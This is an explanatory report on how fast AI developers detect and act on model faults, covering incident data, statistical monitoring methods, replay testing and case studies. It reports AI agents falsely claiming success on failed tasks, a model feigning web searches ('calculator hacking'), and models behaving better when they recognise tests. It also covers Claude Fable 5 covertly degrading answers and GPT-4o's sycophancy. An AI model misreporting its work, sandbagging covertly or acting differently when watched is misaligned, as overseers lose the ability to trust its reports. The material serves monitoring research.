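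Wu (2026) compiled the largest newer collection, in *AIDA*, to study how AI outages affect people who write trading software. Wu reduced 5,291 status reports from January 2025 to October 2026, issued by 17 companies that develop AI models, to 3,085 separate incidents. Of these, 709 lasted between one hour and 24 hours, for a total of 2,586.5 hours and an average of 3.6 hours. That average can't be compared with the figures from Chu and colleagues, because Wu excluded the shortest and longest incidents from it.

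### Why a harmful answer sets off no alarm

Software can easily detect an outage. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Microsoft alert that goes off when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. The alert doesn't detect harmful answers, because a call that returns one on time counts as successful.

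Chen and colleagues compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services. Engineers and customers, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others. The difference is partly due to how new the services were, since 46% of them were still in development or preview, and partly due to the kind of fault. In 14.5% of the severe generative AI incidents, the main symptom was a bad result that the system returned without an error, such as a nonsensical answer or a harmful one that a broken filter had let through. Users often found these incidents.

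Complaints also lead to slower repairs than alerts do. An alert often includes the name of the failing service and a link to instructions for fixing it, while engineers who receive a complaint may first have to work out which team is responsible. On average, the generative AI incidents took 72% longer to mitigate than the others (Microsoft does not allow the actual times to be published). Making the monitors more sensitive would produce more false alarms, which already make up 11.0% of the monitors' alerts about generative AI services, compared with 3.8% for other services.

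Engineers ended 15.2% of the severe generative AI incidents by rolling back software or settings. They changed the code in only 7.6%, although code bugs had caused 21.5%.

Outage recovery times therefore give a rough idea of how fast a company can act once an alarm has gone off and nobody disputes that something is wrong. They are little help in estimating how long it takes to detect a behavioural fault or decide what to do about it. Engineers also get far more practice with outages. The median gap between incidents at ChatGPT was about two days, whereas OpenAI has rarely announced rolling back a model because of its behaviour.

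### Bad answers on status pages

A few status notices concern the quality of answers, but they are hard to pick out. "Degraded performance" often just means that a service is slow, as in Anthropic's *Degraded performance on Claude Console* (2026), which staff closed after 39 minutes. OpenAI publishes availability as an aggregate across all models, subscription tiers and types of error, and a wrong answer delivered on time presumably doesn't change that figure.

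The listed duration of a quality fault can be much shorter than the fault itself, so recovery times calculated from it can be too short. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's notice of a 56.5-hour fault that ended on 28 August 2025, but lists the incident as lasting about nine hours on 29 August. Anthropic opened the notice after the fault had ended, and the nine hours are probably how long the notice stayed open. Anthropic opened its next notice on 8 September, for faults that included one it dated from 5 August. IsDown lists that incident as lasting nine days.

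Records of ordinary outages contain smaller errors of the same kind. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a fault in Claude Opus 5 had lasted 2 hours and 12 minutes, from 16:11 to 18:23 UTC. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6510* (2026) gives the duration as 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Counts of user complaints don't depend on a company's notices. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the analytics company Ookla looked for days when US complaints to Downdetector about an AI app exceeded ten times that app's median. Across four major apps, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. This threshold suits sudden failures, but it would miss a slight decline in a model that doubled complaints for a month.

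### Which dates incident databases record

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Hazards are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

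Each AIID incident has a single date. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to use the day the harm occurred, or the day it began if it continued. If nobody knows that day, editors can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, or failing that, the date of the first public report. The articles about an incident have their own publication dates, so a researcher can measure the time from onset to the first report. AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* links to a chart of this "reporting lag". The chart probably understates the lag, since an incident dated by its first report has a lag of zero.

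*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the AIID's data fields, and none of them records when the developer learned of a fault or corrected it. Editors may add a dated note about a correction or suspension, but they don't have to. Researchers can therefore work out how long a developer took to correct a known fault only by reading the articles behind each incident, and only if those articles give both dates.

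The OECD monitor has a similar limitation, because its definition of an incident includes a "series of events", which may have no clear onset. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), both collections draw heavily or exclusively on news reports, and new entries can take days, weeks or months to appear. Reporters can seldom tell when a company noticed a fault.

Incident records are often dated months after the harm began. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in official filings. Only 4,276 of its 9,001 incident records gave a start date for the harm. Where both dates were known, the record was dated a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the delays ran from 5 to 485 days. For 106 harms, the company disclosed the risk after the harm began, but using the record date would have made the disclosure appear to come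 first. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows a method from epidemiology that uses past reporting delays to estimate how many recent incidents nobody has reported yet.

These studies measure when reports arrived, which may be before or after the developer discovered the problem. They don't measure how long the developer took to respond.

The AIID also leaves out most of the faults that went unrecognised for weeks. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude routine outages and degraded performance, as well as false or offensive answers that led to no documented harm, so the bug that made Claude Code forget its own reasoning in 2026 would not normally qualify. Such faults can be missing from the AIID because they did too little harm, and from status pages because the service never went down.

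### Why the known cases make detection look fast

Journalists tend to report incidents that are new, emotional or clearly harmful. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms are probably under-counted. For example, a child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any single event to report.

Developers know of many faults that outsiders never hear about. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incident records that companies keep private. McGregor, who founded the AIID, blames legal liability for this secrecy in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). A frank written account of a harm could help somebody sue the company, McGregor argues, so the people who understand a failure best have a reason not to document it. Many companies still collect user complaints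 and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without calling the fault a harm. A developer that fixes a fault in response to such a report may never announce the fix.

Some faults are unknown even to the developer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm, because they are spread among developers, users, journalists and others.

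An invented example shows how these gaps affect the average detection lag. Suppose a company's model has ten faults:

| Faults | Detection lag | Publicly known? |
|---|---|---|
| Four that caused an outcry | 1, 1, 2 and 4 days | Yes |
| One subtle fault, described in a post-mortem | 30 days | Yes |
| Three subtle faults, fixed silently | 20, 40 and 60 days | No |
| Two that nobody has found yet | 100 and 200 days so far | No |

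The five cases known to outsiders average 38 ÷ 5 = 7.6 days. The eight known to the company average 158 ÷ 8 = 19.75 days. All ten average at least 458 ÷ 10 = 45.8 days, about six times the outsiders' figure, and this average rises every day that the last two faults remain undiscovered. The median is 2 days for the outsiders' five cases and 25 for all ten. It will stay at 25 however long the last two faults last, because both have already lasted longer than the cases in the middle of the list.

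Companies also catch some faults quickly and never mention them, for example when software stops a staged rollout after a few minutes. If the company had caught 20 more faults within an hour each, the average for all 30 would still be at least 15 days, about twice the outsider's figure, but the median would fall below an hour. With enough quick catches, even the average would drop below 7.6 days. Published cases therefore aren't enough to work out how fast companies detect a typical fault. They are more likely to be misleading about subtle faults, which can last for months before anybody notices.

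Lists of recent cases are also biased towards short lags. A fault that began in October 2026 can appear in a list compiled in early December only if somebody found it within about two months. Faults from that month that take longer to find will be added later, so the average lag for a recent period tends to rise over time.

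## How soon a fault can be detected: statistics and experiments

A developer can use probability theory to calculate how many conversations it has to check before a fault of a given frequency is likely to turn up. This sets limits on how soon the developer should expect to notice a fault, although published cases can't show the expected time itself. Researchers have also tested several ways of finding faults sooner.

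### Rare faults in small trials

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million, at random. The chance of at least one case in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the frequency of the fault. A trial of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 9.5% chance of producing a case. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily, or one every 86 seconds.

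A trial that finds no cases of a fault still gives an upper limit on how common the fault is likely to be. If the fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 clean conversations, a developer can be 95% confident that the fault occurs less than once in about 33,000 conversations. At that limit, a billion conversations a day could still include about 30,000 cases. To rule out a frequency of one in a million with the same confidence, the developer needs three million clean conversations and a reliable way to check them all.

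A staged rollout provides a much larger trial. If the first stage handles 1% of the billion daily conversations, about ten users a day get the dangerous answer. But the developer learns of these cases only if someone reports them or a monitor flags them. If one affected user in 1,000 complains, the first stage produces one complaint every 100 days on average, while the full service produces one a day. A week-long first stage would almost always end without a complaint.

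### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers can learn more from a small trial if they ask the model each question many times. A model that usually refuses to explain how to make a poison may still comply once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, calls the chance that a prompt draws out a harmful answer its elicitation probability. If *n* prompts with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ* are each asked once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). The few most effective prompts often account for much of that chance.

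The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose, as an invented example, that the most effective of 100 prompts works once in 10⁶ tries and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 prompts would then work about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answers.

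Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the most effective prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release the model.

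A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but it is too imprecise to predict whether the first case will come on the first day or the tenth. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but generating enough prompts to check would have been too expensive. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

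Another method, described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), alters a model's internal activity during the test so that it gives rare harmful answers more often. Researchers then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt. At that rate, 500 answers from ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

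### False alarms

After release, a developer can check every conversation with software, which may itself be a language model. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such monitors, measures their miss rate (the share of bad answers they fail to flag) and their false-alarm rate (the share of harmless answers they flag).

Even a low false-alarm rate makes a rare fault hard to detect. If a fault affects 1,000 of a day's billion conversations, a monitor that catches every case but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations will raise about a million false alarms along with the 1,000 true ones. Reading all the flagged conversations at one minute each would take almost 17,000 hours. Counting them would not reveal the fault either, because the number of false alarms varies by about 1,000 from day to day by chance.

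Staff don't have to read every alarm to discover that the fault exists, however. About one alarm in 1,000 is real, so a random sample of 3,000, which seven people could read in a working day, has a 95% chance of including at least one real case. False alarms therefore interfere more with blocking each dangerous answer than with learning that the model gives them, as long as the reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. A second monitor could reduce the reviewers' work. If it passed on only 1% of the false alarms, 10,000 would remain beside the 1,000 real ones. But two monitors built on similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

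Real monitors perform much worse than the imaginary one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI agents that report success on tasks they have failed. A simple text classifier that flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of these false successes, while the best language model doing the same job caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, even though false successes were common, at about 7% of all runs when calculated from these figures. If only one run in 10,000 had been a false success and the classifier's error rates had stayed the same, about one flag in 750 would have been right.

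### Gradual changes

Many faults make an existing problem more common instead of causing a new one. Users give some answers a thumbs-down even when a model works well, so the developer has to decide when an increase in thumbs-downs is too large to be chance. Statisticians call this sequential change detection.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software keeps a running score. Each observation raises the score if it is more likely after the suspected change than before it, and lowers the score if it is less likely. The score never falls below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later deterioration. When the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

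For example, suppose 2% of ratings are normally thumbs-down and the developer wants to detect a rise to 2.2%. Each thumbs-down adds ln(2.2/2) = 0.095 to the score, and each thumbs-up subtracts 0.002. At the normal rate, the subtractions slightly outweigh the additions, and the score stays near zero. At 2.2%, the score rises by an average of about 0.0001 per rating.

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The American mathematician Gary Lorden worked out the best possible compromise in 1971. Much of his early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden compared methods by their average delay in the worst case, given the same average time between false alarms. He proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest delay any method can achieve when false alarms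 are rare. That delay is approximately

delay = ln(*T*) / *D*

where *T* is the average number of observations between false alarms and *D* measures how far the signal shifts. For a rate that changes from *p*₀ to *p*₁, *D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

In the example, *D* is 0.0000989. If the developer accepts one false alarm per billion ratings, ln(*T*) is 20.7 and the delay is about 210,000 ratings. The table gives the delay for other shifts and false-alarm limits.

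| Thumbs-down rate | One false alarm per million ratings | One false alarm per billion ratings |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 2.1% | 550,000 ratings | 830,000 ratings |
| From 2% to 2.2% | 140,000 ratings | 210,000 ratings |
| From 2% to 4% | 1,700 ratings | 2,600 ratings |

Making false alarms 1,000 times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half, while halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long. A service that collects ten million ratings a day would get 210,000 in half an hour. If only 1% of its users had the new version, collecting that many ratings from them would take two days.

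These delays are too optimistic for a real service, because the formula assumes that ratings are independent and that the normal rate is constant. The normal rate can change with the day of the week, the news or the mix of users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The frequency of a typical kind varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes to the system prompt. Whatever the cause, a detector that treated the first week's rate as normal could raise an alarm about a model that had not changed.

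A fault that users enjoy will not raise the thumbs-down rate. The flattering GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's A/B test, so a detector set to flag a rise in that rate would not have caught it, however many ratings it received. A detector set to flag a fall might have gone off, but staff would probably have interpreted the fall as an improvement.

### Tests of live monitoring

A common mistake in monitoring is to repeat an ordinary statistical test whenever new data arrive. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent repetitions have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect on streams of evaluation data in which nothing had changed. A standard test repeated after every observation raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. In streams that did change, some of the test's apparent detections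 were false alarms raised before the change.

The same experiments included an "anytime-valid" test, which limits the total chance of a false alarm no matter how often the developer checks the results. It kept false alarms within the limit and detected every change for which it had enough data. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, also controlled false alarms but missed a subtle change. In many monitoring systems, a language model scores the answers, and that model can change too. If the scoring model becomes stricter, the developer may roll back a healthy model.

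The detection delay depends as much on the kind of change as on the method. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tested an anytime-valid monitor that checks whether a model's predicted probabilities still match what happens. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a slow one, and 1,919 for one that began in one part of the data and spread. The last pattern resembles a fault that at first affects only one language or one group of customers, where the many normal answers dilute the few bad ones.

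Faults are hardest to detect when there has never been a fault-free period to compare against. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning getting worse during long conversations. In the first study, the best monitor detected 6.7% of the changes at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of cases, which is little better than chance. In the second study, the decline began with the first turn, so the conversations meant to show normal behaviour were already getting worse. A fault present at launch poses the same problem for any monitor that learns what is normal from the product's own record.

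An alarm also does not identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can change, including users' requests, the model, the documents it searches, its tools and the rules on what it refuses. Rolling back the model corrects only some of these changes.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can reduce the detection lag by testing a new model on real conversations before release. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with one GPT-5 model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model then checked the replies for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers later compared the results with the new model's behaviour in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

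For problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, could make predictions for 13 of these changes. They got seven of the 13 right, while the replays got 12.

Predicting exact frequencies was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They had improved their method and revised the predictions after GPT-5.4's release, though before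 anyone on the team looked at the results from real use.

The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test system and the live one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two systems had matched perfectly. Better engineering could therefore improve the forecasts considerably. But a replay that runs on separate equipment can't reveal a fault in the servers that handle real traffic.

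One advantage of real conversations is that the model is less likely to recognise a test and behave unusually well. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of conventional tests, but only about 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replays.

Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased agent might delete files or send private data during the test. The team therefore had a second model simulate the agent's tool responses, using the original session and a copy of the code the agent was working on. When a third model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could not tell them apart. The tests used OpenAI employees' coding sessions, which may be easier to reconstruct than customers' work.

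The replays of ChatGPT conversations left out business customers, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Like any small trial, they also miss most very rare faults.

### Detecting changes from outside

Customers and researchers have no access to a developer's internal data, but they can test a model's answers for changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. It can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones or with answers from an official copy of the model.

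The test sends the same prompts many times to collect a set of answers from each model, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. If answers within each set match more often than answers from different sets, the models probably differ. Shuffling the answers between the two sets and repeating the count shows how often chance would produce such a gap.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models by storing their weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected these changes in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It detected a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision much less often. It detected a switch to a different model more easily, unless the two models were closely related.

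The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and its code and data are public.

A passed test doesn't prove that a service is running the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, and found several whose answers differed from those from the official APIs. It warns that the test covers only the prompts in the sample, so an audit that asks a model to continue Wikipedia articles could miss a fault in its medical answers.

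Continuous monitoring has to be cheap. The test by Gao and colleagues would cost about $146 a year to check one model hourly at GPT-4.1's prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that would cost 14 cents a year. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. Even a small change to the weights shifts these probabilities. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities.

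The researchers checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. They compared each day's 24 answers with the previous day's, so a small change could take up to a day to show clearly. None of the four providers they asked confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

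A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without the probabilities. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A slight change to the model can then make it produce the same word every time. The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that Together AI had replaced one Mistral model with another on 29 January 2026. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so this design could not have confirmed a fault sooner.

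These methods show when a model changed, which could help outsiders establish when a fault began, but they don't show whether the model got worse. They also work poorly when a fault affects few requests. The first of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 initially sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, a program asking one question an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

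### Faults that nobody has thought to test for

Most of these methods require someone to specify the fault in advance. Jones and colleagues needed a rule for deciding whether an answer was harmful, and CUSUM requires a number to track. Williams and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each of their 20 kinds of misbehaviour. None of the 20 is flattery in general, although encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally and reinforcing delusions come close. The replays predicted 10.6 cases of encouraging emotional dependence per 100,000 answers, and real users encountered 32.1. For reinforcing delusions, the replays predicted 3.1 cases and users encountered 5.2.

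The OpenAI team also used software to search the conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 conversations, they calculated that they could expect to find any new fault that occurred at least once in 35,000. By the rule of three, a sample that size would rule out anything more common than one in 233,000. The team's limit is a higher rate because they wanted at least ten examples of a fault before relying on the software to detect it, and they allowed for up to ten new faults at once. In a service with a billion conversations a day, a fault just below their limit would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

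That calculation assumes the software recognises every new fault that appears ten times. The only evidence for this is that when Williams and colleagues ran the search on a replay for GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which they already knew about from real use. They found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but the search might have overlooked faults that looked like good service, as flattery and the goblin habit could.

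## When developers keep a faulty model running or bring a withdrawn one back

A monitor or a user's complaint usually only leads a developer to suspect a fault, and staff have to decide what to do with the model while they investigate. Some organisations leave a model running long after they have confirmed the fault. In each case below, the organisation knew of the fault and controlled the service, so most of the delay was time spent deciding what to do.

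| Case | Fault known | Outcome | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's MyCity chatbot | Late March 2024 | Offline by 4 February 2026 | About 22 months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Early August 2025 at the latest | Retired on 13 February 2026 | About six months |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research | 9 June 2026 | Change announced on 10 June | About a day |
| Meta's use of Instagram photos | 7 July 2026 | Removed by 10 July | About three days |

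### Weighing a report that may be false

Suppose someone reports that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a common medicine. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *h* the harm per hour if it is, and *c* the cost per hour of withdrawing the model, including the cost to users who lose a useful service. The developer should withdraw the model at once if

*p* × *h* > *c*

In a made-up example where *h* is $50,000 and *c* is $10,000, the developer should withdraw the model whenever *p* is above 20%. If staff think the report has a 30% chance of being true, the expected harm from waiting is $15,000 an hour. That is more than *c*, so they should switch the model off.

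Switching a model off and on again also has a one-off cost, *S*, because customers have to change their code and engineers have to restart servers. If the report is true, the developer will have to pay this cost sooner or later, so it counts against early withdrawal only if the report is false. For an investigation that takes *T* hours, the condition becomes

*p* × *h* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *S* / *T*

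The table uses *p* = 30% and *S* = $60,000. It adds a third option, a filter that prevents 80% of the harm but costs $1,000 an hour because it also blocks some harmless requests.

| Choice during the investigation | Expected cost over 6 hours | Expected cost over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | $90,000 | $360,000 |
| Withdraw it | $102,000 | $282,000 |
| Add the filter | $24,000 | $96,000 |

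Without a filter, the developer should withdraw the model only if the investigation will take longer than 8.4 hours. Optimistic staff can easily misjudge this. If they expect every morning to have an answer by the afternoon, waiting will seem better than withdrawal each day, and the model may stay up for weeks. Setting a deadline at the start would prevent this.

If withdrawal would do $8,000 of harm an hour to people who depend on the service, *c* rises to $18,000 and the threshold for *p* rises from 20% to 36%. Advance notice can reduce this harm, but it also keeps the faulty model running for longer.

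A developer that withdraws models on weak evidence may also attract false reports, such as from pranksters or competitors. Suppose it receives ten reports a month and three are true. If quick withdrawals attract another 20 false reports, the chance that a given report is true falls from 30% to 10%, which is below the threshold. The developer would have good reason to leave the model running after a typical report, even though three reports a month are still true. Asking for the exact prompt helps because staff can try it within minutes, and if they get the same dangerous answer, *p* is close to 1.

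The rule also assumes that the person deciding counts harm to everyone. If a company expects lawsuits and lost trust to cost it only a tenth of the harm, it will act as if *h* were $5,000 and keep the model running even when it is certain of the fault.

### MyCity: 22 months of unlawful advice

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it advised users to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

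Then-mayor Eric Adams accepted that the bot had problems and said his team would fix them. THE CITY (2024) reported on 2 April, the week after the first article, that the bot was still encouraging illegal behaviour. The city had changed the page to label the bot more prominently as "a beta product" and to tell visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University called the decision to leave the bot online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

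By the rule above, the city should probably have withdrawn the bot. Anyone could check the bad answers against the law, so *p* was close to 1. Withdrawal would have done little harm because the city had another website with government information, and it sent visitors there when it finally closed the bot. Adams could reply that the bot was useful often enough to keep while staff improved it. Staff did improve some answers and apparently limited the questions it would accept. But people who ask about a law because they don't know it can't tell which answers are wrong, and the disclaimer asked them to check everything elsewhere, which defeated much of the bot's purpose.

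In late January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who had inherited a $12 billion budget gap, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. A month earlier, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) had found that the wider MyCity programme had achieved very little after more than four years and $100 million in spending. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the bot as a possible saving. The bot was offline by 4 February, about a week after Mamdani's remarks.

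### GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period and that each consumer account lost the older models as soon as it received the new one. The removal was a product change rather than an emergency withdrawal, since one of OpenAI's stated aims for GPT-5 was to spare users from choosing between models.

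Many users protested, some because they relied on GPT-4o for creative work or for what one called "emotional nuance". Shortly before noon Pacific time on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring the model back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it in their menu by default. OpenAI could restore it quickly because the company had kept GPT-4o in the API and so still had servers running it.

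A technical failure had made the protest worse. Altman said in a post, reproduced by Willison (2025), that the software for choosing between GPT-5's modes had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some users were therefore comparing GPT-4o with a faulty version of its replacement.

OpenAI knew GPT-4o had faults when it restored the model. Shortly before the launch, it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In late October Altman said the model was harming some users, but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being. The Wall Street Journal's account of the retirement, republished by To Vima, shows why the decision was hard. The Human Line Project, a victims' support group, had collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said most involved GPT-4o. But Brandon Estrella, a marketer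 in Arizona, credited the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt.

These accounts show that people who had become attached to GPT-4o could be harmed whether OpenAI kept the model or removed it, so keeping it only for its existing fans would not have been a safe compromise. Withdrawing it more slowly, with support for those users, might have been better than either the sudden removal in August or six more months of service. The accounts can't show whether GPT-4o prevented more harm than it caused.

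On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, after Altman had promised "plenty of notice". The company said that it had improved newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates demand, because only paying users could select the model, and they had to find it in a submenu for each new chat. According to To Vima, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

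OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, where they said they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Journal. If that was a major reason, the withdrawal was incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model stayed available through the API, and business and education customers could use it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were already building their own replacements.

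### Two reversals within days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed a hidden restriction in the model about a day later. When Fable 5 detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, it deliberately weakened its answer without telling the user. The model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, described the restriction. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

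Researchers objected within hours. They could respond so quickly because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction, which few of them could have detected from the model's answers alone. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over such requests. The company kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. According to its explanation in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, a visible safeguard would have taken longer to make robust because users can probe it to find its limits. A hidden one could be narrower and let the company launch quickly with few false alarms. Making the safeguard visible would therefore mean blocking more harmless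 requests, at least at first.

The decision took about a day, but it is unclear how long the change took to carry out. Anthropic promised to start the change that week and to add part of it to the API "in the next few days". The US government's order took Fable 5 offline on the Friday, so some customers may not have seen the change until July.

A month later, Meta withdrew a new feature just as publicly. The feature let people name a public Instagram account and use that person's photos to make AI images. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), it worked with any adult's public account. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) is stamped 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and Meta announced in an update at 3:45 p.m. on 10 July that the feature was no longer available. If the feature opened with the announcement, it was public for at most 76 hours and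 40 minutes.

Account holders who objected to the Muse Image feature had to opt out. SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, urged its members to change their settings (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). The feature was working as Meta had announced, so the company only had to accept that this was a problem, not investigate whether the complaints were true. Meta gave up little by removing the feature, because the rest of Muse Image stayed online. PPC Land notes that the company did not say how many images people had made with the feature or how many accounts they had used.

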